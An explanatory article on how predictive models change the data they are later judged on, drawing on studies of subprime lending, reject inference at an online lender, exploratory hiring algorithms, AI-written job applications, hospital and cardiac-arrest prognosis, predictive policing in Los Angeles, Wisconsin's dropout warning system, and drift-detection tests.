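For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage points.

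| Loans issued in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped, but each new version was still fitted mostly to data from years when lenders had screened more carefully. Rajan and colleagues say that about half of the remaining error persisted after the house-price test. In their table, the share is 59 percent for 2005 and 40 percent for 2006. Even these shares may overstate the effect of lost screening, because state averages understate the fall in house prices in the worst-hit cities.

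They also looked at two other explanations. Cheaper funding might have led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, but they would then have charged those borrowers more, which would have widened the spread of interest rates. Or borrowers might have inflated their credit scores before applying, but then their scores should have dropped soon after they got the loan, especially among people with low scores. In a separate set of loan records, such drops were more common among people with high scores.

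These figures come from a draft dated January 2009. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reaches the same conclusion about which defaults the model missed. It adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased, which makes sense if lenders no longer used what they privately knew to set the rate.

### Securitisation or the model

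This shift came at least partly from outside the models. Securitisation set it off, and securitisation grew for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of default models. Investors wanted more of these loans at a time when the American government had stopped issuing 30-year bonds.

But selling loans made soft information worthless to lenders only because investors valued the loans from the reported variables alone. Lenders adapted to that formula much as the Kenyan participants adapted to theirs, and stopped paying to collect information it left out. The model does seem to have caused this part of the shift, although the case differs from the standard theory in two ways. The lenders responded, while the borrowers whom the model scored may have done nothing new. The shift also could have happened without any change in the formula, because the share of loans it priced grew. The theorists' D(θ) does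 not account for how widely people use the model.

The evidence is somewhat indirect. Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how many loans each lender sold, so they relied on the rise in securitisation across the whole market, and many other things also rose in those years. All the loans in their data, including those from 1997, were eventually sold. They built their default model afterwards to imitate models in use at the time, such as the one from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which in November 2007 raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

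A sizeable part of the forecasting error probably came from lenders' response to how investors priced the loans, but not all of it was feedback from a model.

### 1,967 loans approved without a score

The low default rates in the early subprime records were for borrowers who had passed an interview that the records did not mention. Most lenders have a related problem, known as selective labels, because they see whether applicants repay only when they approve the loan. To find out how much this matters, a lender has to make loans it would normally refuse.

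Monedo, an online lender, approved some applicants for small loans in Spain without scoring them, to learn how the whole range of applicants would repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), three of whose authors had worked at Monedo, analyses applications from 2013 to 2019. Of these applicants, Monedo had scored and approved 39,579, scored and refused 18,047, and approved 1,967 without scoring them.

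Among the borrowers approved by score, 39 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 66 percent of those approved without a score. Monedo usually approved between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. At an approval rate of 30 percent, these figures imply that about 78 percent of the people it refused would have fallen behind, assuming that both groups of borrowers applied under similar conditions. The scorecard (the lender's scoring model) was therefore right about most of the people it turned away, but Monedo's ordinary records could not have shown that the other 22 percent would have repaid.

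Kozodoi and colleagues also used the unscored loans to check the usual way of testing a scorecard. They trained a scorecard on approved borrowers and tested it on other approved borrowers, as lenders normally do, then compared the result with its performance on the 1,967 unscored loans. The scorecard's true AUC was 0.80, and the usual test was typically off by 0.12. If a lender had approved the 20 to 40 percent of applicants with the best scores, about 24 percent of them would have defaulted, and the usual test's estimate of that rate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the usual test's estimates as overoptimistic.

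### What corrections recover

Lenders have long tried to guess how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues found it much more useful for testing a scorecard than for training one.

For testing, they add the refused applicants to the approved ones and give each refused applicant a random outcome, using the default risk predicted by the existing scorecard. An applicant with a predicted risk of 70 percent defaults in about 70 percent of the draws. They measure the scorecard's performance over many repetitions and average the results. The predictions for refused applicants are biased too, since they come from a model trained on approved ones, but including these applicants still reduced the typical error from 0.12 to 0.01 for the AUC and from 3.6 to 1.3 points for the default rate.

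Training gained less. The table shows how scorecards trained in different ways performed on the unscored loans.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Default rate among the best-scored 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All counted as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Left out, with more weight on approved borrowers who resemble the wider pool | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Outcomes guessed for a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

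Counting every refusal as a default is the most harmful choice here, because it trains the new scorecard to repeat the old one's mistakes. Five of the nine corrections in the comparison did worse overall than leaving refused applicants out.

The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed themselves, sets aside the refused applicants who are least like the approved ones. It then predicts outcomes only where a simple model is most confident, and repeats this a few times. In their simulations, predicting outcomes for 3 to 9 percent of refused applicants worked best. Predicting them for all refused applicants made the training data look like the full population but added many wrong outcomes.

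In the simulations, where the researchers knew every outcome, missing labels raised the default rate among approved borrowers by 6 percentage points, and the best correction removed about a quarter of that increase. Nobody can calculate the same share for Monedo, because the 18,047 refused applications have no outcomes.

Corrections also depend on why applicants were refused. If the scorecard alone decides, the records contain everything behind the decision. If staff overrule it for reasons they don't write down, borrowers with the same recorded features differ in ways that aren't in the data. In the simulations, an older method that models approval and default together outperformed the new one only when staff had overruled the scorecard in more than 20 percent of cases. The early subprime lenders, with their unrecorded interviews, may well have been in that position.

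Random approvals avoid the guesswork, but they are expensive. The 1,967 borrowers produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of Monedo's usual borrowers would have. Kozodoi and colleagues assume elsewhere that the average loan is $375 at 17 percent interest and that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. On those assumptions, the sample cost the lender a little over $100,000. Several hundred borrowers also took on debts they could not repay, which they might have avoided if the lender had used the scorecard.

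### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An employer has the same problem with the applicants it doesn't interview, but it has better ways than random selection to choose whom to learn about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired only about 10 percent of those it interviewed.

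Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both estimated an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, starting from the records of 2016 and 2017 and updating as they went through 2018 and early 2019. The ordinary one chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{p}(x) + 1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\,V^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

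Here p̂(x) is the estimated chance of being hired for someone with features x, and x̄ is the average applicant. V measures the variety in those features among the people the algorithm has learned from so far. The bonus is large for an applicant with unusual features and shrinks as the company interviews more similar applicants.

As a simpler example, suppose the company has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 12 percent of them, but has interviewed only ten theatre graduates and hired one. The ordinary algorithm ranks the economists first, at 12 percent against 10. An algorithm that uses the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval compares 15 percent for the economists with 29 percent for the theatre graduates, so it selects more theatre graduates for interview. If the company has still hired only 10 percent of them after 200 interviews, their upper limit falls to 14 percent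 and the economists rank first again. If the theatre graduates do well, the company has found good candidates it would otherwise have missed.

In the real applications, the bonus made a large difference to who would get an interview:

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
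| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13 percent of the pool. The ordinary algorithm would have cut their share of interviews by more than half. It retrained after every 100 applicants, but this could not correct the problem because the new data came only from people it had already selected. The algorithm with the bonus was not instructed to increase diversity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, Black and Hispanic applicants still received 14 percent of the interviews, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

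The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, since many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues based the estimates on the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, giving more weight to the kinds of people the algorithms tended to select. This method works only if recruiters had no useful information beyond what was in the records.

They could test that assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the stricter ones should have chosen better candidates, but they did not.

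The random assignment also allowed a more cautious comparison among applicants who were interviewed only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Of these, the company hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the algorithm with the bonus and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. The high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic (9.8 against 6.9 percent). With the ordinary algorithm, high scorers were again hired more often but were much less likely to be Black or Hispanic (4.5 against 13.9 percent). The gain in hiring is smaller in this comparison than in the table, but the two algorithms still differ in whether Black and Hispanic applicants are more or less likely to score highly.

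No algorithm actually chose who was interviewed, which especially affects the results for the bonus. If the algorithm with the bonus selected 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five, it could learn from only those five. Its estimates for theatre graduates would then stay uncertain, and it would keep selecting them for longer than it would in live use. The 24.3 percent may therefore be higher than a working system would produce over the same period.

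Li and colleagues also found little sign that either algorithm learned much over the 16 months of data. The algorithm with the bonus showed a clear advantage only when they simulated a change in applicants. When they made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed, it detected the change sooner than the other algorithm. When they made minority applicants less likely to succeed, it soon selected fewer of them, which a quota would not have done.

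The outcome "hired" also reflects the company's own judgment. If its interviewers undervalue some kinds of people, both algorithms learn to do the same, and extra interviews will not correct this. Job-performance ratings would be a better test, but Li and colleagues had these for only 180 employees.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Since late 2022, language models have changed job applications. A letter tailored to a job description used to take time to write. Economists call this a costly signal. If capable and interested workers find such letters easier to write, employers can learn something about applicants from whether they write one.

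In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers learned this way from proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short-term work. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal matched the job. Before such models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

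Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

The site launched that tool in April 2023 for members on its more expensive plans. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. Workers used the tool for about 17 percent of all cover letters. Those whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most, so letters became more alike.

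The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with a bidder) fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it, so workers who still wrote careful letters themselves benefited less from doing so. Employers with recent experience on the site adjusted more than newcomers did.

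Letters still carry some information. Workers could edit the tool's draft before sending it, and the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of about 0.44 percent. But workers may spend longer on letters for jobs they already have a good chance of getting.

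As letters became less useful, employers relied more on workers' past records. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. That advantage could also grow over time, because workers need jobs to earn reviews and the site ranks bidders by reputation. A newcomer who never gets a first job can't build a record, much like a refused borrower, whose repayment nobody observes.

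The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market using data from before language models, then simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, the least able fifth were hired 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. Cui and colleagues studied actual outcomes in the first five months after the tool's launch and found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs.

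The two results can both be right, since a market can fill as many jobs as before with less capable people. The simulation is harder to reconcile with the lack of a fall in wages, but it removes the signal entirely, while most letters in those months did not come from the tool.

If an employer trained its screening model on cover letters from 2022, the later change in letters due to ChatGPT is outside shift, because applicants would have started using ChatGPT whatever model the employer had chosen. The shift becomes model-caused when applicants begin to write for that screening model in particular.

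### Screening models and their own prose

Applicants may have good reason to write their résumés with a language model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that language models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by people, even after controlling for the quality of the text. Larger models had a stronger preference, possibly because they are more sensitive to features of their own style. An employer that switches to a larger screening model could therefore make the bias worse.

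Employers on Freelancer.com, by contrast, gave tailored letters less weight as the letters became easy to produce, and the change was larger among employers who had hired on the site recently. A screening model that scores its own prose higher gives machine-written applications more weight just as they become common, and nothing corrects this unless someone compares the model's choices with how the people it selected later perform.

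These tests used prepared résumés, so they can't measure how many real applicants lose interviews this way. An employer's own records would not easily show it either. If the applicants its model favours do better at work, the model may be identifying good candidates, or better candidates may be more likely to write with the same model. To tell these apart, the employer would need to know which tool each applicant had used, which few applicants disclose.

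### Different causes, same records

In the earlier example, a lender's default rate rose from 5 to 10.5 percent among people with one particular score. The lender may have stopped interviewing applicants, applicants may have learned to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, or rents may have gone up. The records of scores and repayments could be identical in all three cases, but the remedy would be to bring back the interviews in the first, change the weights in the score in the second, and allow for the economy in the third.

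Rajan and colleagues made progress on this problem by checking each explanation against other evidence, such as the spread of interest rates or whether scores dropped after the loan. This method only works for explanations that someone has thought of and has the data to check.

The 52 percent fall may be partly due to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, five weeks before Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. Cui and colleagues could estimate the tool's effect on individual letters by comparing workers who had access with workers who did not. They had no such comparison for the reaction of employers, who all faced the same market, so the 52 percent is a difference between before and after the launch.

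Records also leave out what people would have done under another system. Experiments have found that applicants describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them, but an employer's files contain only the description it received. Monedo's random approvals have the same limit, because they showed how people repaid when the lender ignored their scores, but those people had presumably filled in their applications expecting to be scored. A hold-out group can show the effect of the model's decisions, but to learn how expecting to be scored changes applications, a lender would have to tell some applicants beforehand that it won't score them.

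## Records from hospitals, police forces and schools

Unlike lenders, hospitals and schools usually learn what happened to everyone, including the patients and pupils with the worst predictions. But their staff act on predictions to change the outcome, so the records don't show what would have happened if they hadn't acted. The difference their actions make could be large or very small, and several of the best studies could not detect one.

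### Withdrawing treatment after cardiac arrest

Fybish and Susnjak used a hypothetical case in which a forecast of death leads doctors to stop treatment. Something similar happens in real hospitals after cardiac arrest, although doctors make the forecasts rather than a machine learning model. Many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. If doctors expect the brain not to recover, they often withdraw life support, and the patient dies whether or not the forecast was right.

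Suppose 100 patients have a certain brain-wave pattern, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors consider the pattern hopeless and withdraw treatment from 90. If the remaining 10 patients are typical, one of them recovers. The records then show a recovery rate of 1 percent for this pattern instead of 10 percent, and a model trained on them would learn the 1 percent rate.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to find out how often patients with some chance of recovery die this way. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a second arrest, and doctors may have withheld some treatment from them too. Small groups of experts reviewed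 all 1,431 deaths, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought it this high | Cases where all experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8 percent figure counts all 913 patients to whom even one expert gave at least a 1 percent chance of recovery. If their average chance was 5 percent, which is probably generous, 46 of them would have recovered, in addition to the 620 patients who did. Those deaths would matter a great deal, but the overall recovery rate would have risen only from 26 to 28 percent.

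The estimates are also opinions, made by experts who knew that the patients had died. In almost half the cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was above 1 percent. They may have been too pessimistic, since they had learned from records in which doctors withdrew treatment from similar patients. The timing of the withdrawals gives some reason to worry, because half of those for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

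A more direct test is to follow patients whose treatment continues. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. None of those 33 had shown two or more of the standard bad signs within 14 days. Single signs were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later recovered well had no pupil or corneal reflexes.

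This is good evidence that forecasts based on several signs are mostly right, and that withdrawal of treatment does not explain all of their apparent accuracy. But with so few recoveries, the true error rate could be about 9 percent. The study also left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early. Their signs were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, but nobody can know how they would have fared. Self-fulfilling forecasts seem most likely when doctors act early on a single sign.

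### Four hospital models after launch

A hospital could look for model-caused shift by comparing a model's accuracy before and after clinicians start using it. Kopanitsa (2026) made this comparison in *Validation is not enough* for four models that a large healthcare organisation used unchanged for 18 to 24 months.

| What the model predicts | AUC before launch | AUC in first 6 months | AUC later | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope later |
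|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. With a slope of 0.69, if one patient's predicted odds of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) are four times another's, the actual odds are only about 2.6 times as high.

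All four models became less accurate, but there is little evidence that clinicians' use of them was the reason. Accuracy fell mainly as more input data went missing or arrived late, such as laboratory results still pending when the model made its prediction. For the first two models, Kopanitsa also had records of how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts. Calibration was about six times as strongly associated with missing data as with these responses, and the second association could easily be zero.

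This null result deserves some weight because it comes closest to directly measuring clinicians' reactions. Still, a doctor can acknowledge an alert without treating the patient, and the study had no comparison group without the models. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out, since an alert can lead a doctor either to treat the patient early enough to avoid intensive care or to transfer the patient there sooner.

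Even a clear fall in accuracy could be a sign of benefit, as in the proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain how such benefit distorts the record of a model's alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate, so 40 percent of the alerts are right and the model catches 40 of 60 cases. After launch, doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their 40 cases. In the records, only 20 percent of the alerts now appear right and the model appears to have caught 20 of 40 cases, although its predictions are the same as before.

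A model appears to perform worse when doctors respond to its predictions more effectively. In one set of simulations by Ansari and colleagues, a model that raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points appeared to catch about 40 percent fewer cases than it really did.

Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment. The model's predictions had apparently reflected what doctors already suspected. Accuracy measured before launch may therefore already be misleading, although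 this is not model-caused shift.

The evidence on whether hospital alerts change outcomes is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, describes one trial of sepsis monitoring that found shorter stays and fewer deaths and another that found no material effect. In a third study, deaths fell after the launch of a model, but once the researchers subtracted the change in a comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the model had no effect.

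*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, also a review, reports a 17 percent relative fall in deaths after one hospital introduced a sepsis model. Another study found 18.7 percent fewer deaths when staff confirmed alerts within three hours. The second comparison is weak because staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill.

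Even a sepsis alert that saves many lives may hardly affect the model's own data, because the model predicts whether patients develop sepsis, and prompt antibiotics mainly prevent them from dying of it.

### Two maps for Los Angeles patrols

In the urn simulation of predictive policing, officers record crime where the software sends them, and those records lead the software to send them back. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Los Angeles that allows a partial check of this. Between November 2011 and January 2013, in three police divisions, an algorithm and a human analyst each produced maps marking twenty small boxes where they predicted the most burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day officers received one of the two sets of maps, chosen at random, and they did not know that there were two kinds.

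Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The table adds up their figures for the three divisions, including one division whose figures they had scaled to equal numbers of each kind of day.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41 / 45 / 14% | 41 / 46 / 13% |
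| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share inside the boxes | 49 / 40 / 12% | 56 / 34 / 10% |

The ethnic mix of all arrests was almost identical on analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). With more than 10,000 arrests, the trial would probably have detected a difference of more than two or three percentage points. However, only 3 percent of arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a marked bias there would barely have changed the overall mix.

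Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 7 percentage points higher on algorithm days. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), because it is based on fewer than 500 arrests. Total arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, which was clearly not due to chance. The algorithm had picked places with two to three times as much reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were the same or lower.

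The trial does not refute the runaway loop, partly because it was short. It lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, compared with 1,000 days in the Oakland simulation. The software retrained every morning on the previous 365 days of crime reports, and in Foothill, one of the three divisions, more than half of those days still came from before the trial when it ended. The reports were of thefts and burglaries, mostly from the public, and did not include arrests, so an arrest in a box did not make the software more likely to send officers back there.

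The design would also have hidden a feedback loop that built up slowly, because crimes reported on an algorithm day went into the records that both the algorithm and the analyst used the next morning. Any lasting distortion would have affected both algorithm days and analyst days. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee that the days are independent.

If anything, patrols may lower the software's later risk ratings for these crimes. When police used the algorithm's maps, an average amount of patrol time was associated with a 7.4 percent fall in crime. With the analysts' maps, the fall was 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant, and the trial could not establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols do prevent burglaries, victims report fewer of them, and the software then rates those places as safer. The original prediction would then be self-defeating,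 and the model does not account for this.

Brantingham and Mohler, two of the three researchers who analysed the arrests, disclose that they are founders and directors of PredPol, which sells predictive policing software. The three researchers limit their conclusion to software of this kind and say that pessimism may be warranted if the data include arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

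### Pupils on either side of a threshold in Wisconsin

The state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It gave pupils in the years before high school a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of their chance of graduating on time, and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it with records of more than 200,000 pupils. (Juan Perdomo also led the work on the convergence theorem for retraining.)

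The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 percent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate and under 70 percent of those labelled high. These figures do not measure whether the labels helped anyone, because high-risk pupils differed from the others in many ways.

To separate the effect of the label from those differences, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was therefore labelled high risk and one with 0.756 moderate risk, although their predicted chances of graduating were almost the same. If pupils this close to the cut-off are otherwise alike, a sudden difference in their graduation rates must come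 from the label.

The researchers took the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off and fitted the equation

$$Y = \alpha + \tau H + \gamma d + \beta dH$$

Here Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time, H is 1 if the label was high risk, and d is the score's distance from the cut-off. The terms with γ and β let the graduation rate rise or fall gradually with the score, at a different pace on each side. τ is the jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off, apart from these gradual changes.

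The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A similar comparison of moderate and low risk gave an estimate of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both results are compatible with no effect or with quite a large one. A comparison of this size would detect an effect four times out of five only if the effect were at least nearly 10 points.

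The method also measures only the label's effect near the cut-off. A counsellor who read the scores rather than the labels would have treated pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike, so the method would miss any help that depended on the score. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether adding the scores to the pupils' other data improved predictions of graduation. They found no clear effect there either.

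The scores were too pessimistic, but most of the error must have a cause other than the effect of the warnings. Among white pupils who had an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, the typical score was about 0.35, a gap of 45 points. Scores would be too pessimistic if warnings led to help and the help worked, but an effect of 5 or even 12 points is too small to explain most of that gap.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, which is a likely reason for the weak effect. It also notes that the state did not systematically record what schools did. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores each year. The discontinuity analysis covered only those districts, so districts that did not look at the scores cannot explain the weak effect.

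Schools may also have had no effective help to offer. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly but the other measured outcomes did not change. If a model uses attendance as a feature, a result like that would change its inputs but not the outcome it predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools mostly did not need individual forecasts to find pupils who needed help. Of the 11 percent of pupils rated worst by a model that used individual data, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of a same-sized group picked by a model that used only school and district data. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be easier to act on.

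### What decides the size of the shift

When staff act on a prediction to change the predicted outcome, a rough estimate of the resulting shift is

$$\text{change in outcome rate} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share treated differently} \times \text{effect of the treatment}$$

In Wisconsin, 11 percent of pupils received the high-risk label. The 4.8-point estimate already combines the last two factors, because it averages over pupils who got extra help and pupils who did not. If that estimate is right and holds for all high-risk pupils, the label raised the state's graduation rate by about half a point, or some 340 more graduates in each year group of 65,000. That gain is worth having, but a school system that watched only its yearly graduation rate would struggle to tell it from ordinary variation.

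By the same formula, an accurate model can cause almost no shift. The product is zero if nobody acts on the model's predictions or if the action doesn't work. After cardiac arrest, by contrast, doctors withdrew treatment for neurological reasons from 36 percent of patients, and withdrawal nearly always leads to death. The size of the shift then depends on how many of those patients could have recovered, and the experts could not agree on that number.

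A shift grows over time only if the changed data is used for training. The four hospital models were never retrained, so even if doctors had prevented many of the predicted outcomes, the models would not have learned to underestimate the risk. Forecasts after cardiac arrest can reinforce themselves without any software, because researchers use past deaths to work out which signs indicate no hope of recovery, and doctors then rely on that research.

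In Wisconsin, pupils' outcomes took years to reach the training data. The state trained a new model every year, but only on pupils old enough for it to know whether they had graduated. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Anyone looking for feedback in the first five years of scores would have found none, because the training data did not yet include any pupils who had been scored.

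## Tests of methods for detecting model-caused shift

Lenders and hospitals have good tools for noticing that data have changed, but finding out whether the model changed them is much harder. That requires either detailed records of how staff responded to the model or a group of people whose cases the model did not influence. Researchers have tested most of the available methods only on simulated shifts.

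### Stability indices and drift detectors

Many lenders monitor a scorecard with the population stability index. They divide applicants into score bands and compare each band's share of current applicants, a, with its share of the training data, e:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 means a major shift. If the low, middle and high bands used to hold 30, 40 and 30 percent of applicants and now hold 15, 40 and 45 percent, the index is about 0.16, and the lender should investigate the change.

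The index would be 0.16 whether applicants had learned to raise their scores or the lender had opened a branch in a richer district. It also does not measure outcomes. In the earlier subprime example, the default rate at one score rose from 5 to 10.5 percent when the lender stopped interviewing applicants, but the index is zero because the applicants stayed the same.

Drift detectors process cases one at a time and raise an alarm when the data or the model's errors change. One of the best known, DDM (Drift Detection Method), tracks the model's error rate and raises an alarm when that rate climbs about three standard errors above its lowest level so far. Another, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), stores a window of recent values and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

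An error-based detector such as DDM raises no alarm when a model-caused shift makes the model look more accurate. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and 60 of them would die even with treatment. If doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from all 100, perhaps 98 die. The model's error rate for these patients then falls from 40 percent to 2 percent.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested the detectors DDM and ADWIN on simulated data in which a correct prediction made similar cases more common. DDM missed the shift in every setting because the shift did not raise the error rate. ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest shift when the model predicted 1 for values above zero and 0 for the rest. It could not reliably detect any shift when the model guessed at random, but random guesses don't push the data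 in any particular direction, so there was little shift to detect. Even a correct ADWIN alarm does not show that the model caused the shift, since a shift with an outside cause would also trigger it.

### Alarms only for harmful shift

Many changes in the data do not harm a model, and investigating each one wastes staff time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that raises an alarm only if the error has grown by more than a chosen tolerance.

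The test first calculates an upper bound on the model's original error, using records from before the launch. After the launch, it calculates a lower bound on the average error so far and updates that bound with every new outcome. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

For example, a model with a 10 percent error rate on 1,000 old records might have an upper bound of 12.5 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm level is 17.5 percent. If 25 of the first 100 decisions are wrong, the lower bound might be only 12 percent, because 100 cases are weak evidence. If the error rate is still 25 percent after 1,000 decisions, the lower bound will be around 20 percent and the test will raise an alarm.

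An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single look at the data. A lender that recalculated one after every loan would have many chances to get a false alarm, and in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas the false-alarm rate soon passed the intended 10 percent. Their test uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit, however long the test runs.

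The test was tried on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of several ways to distort the images, only shifting the digits to a new position consistently raised the error enough to trigger an alarm, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. The size of a change in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms a model.

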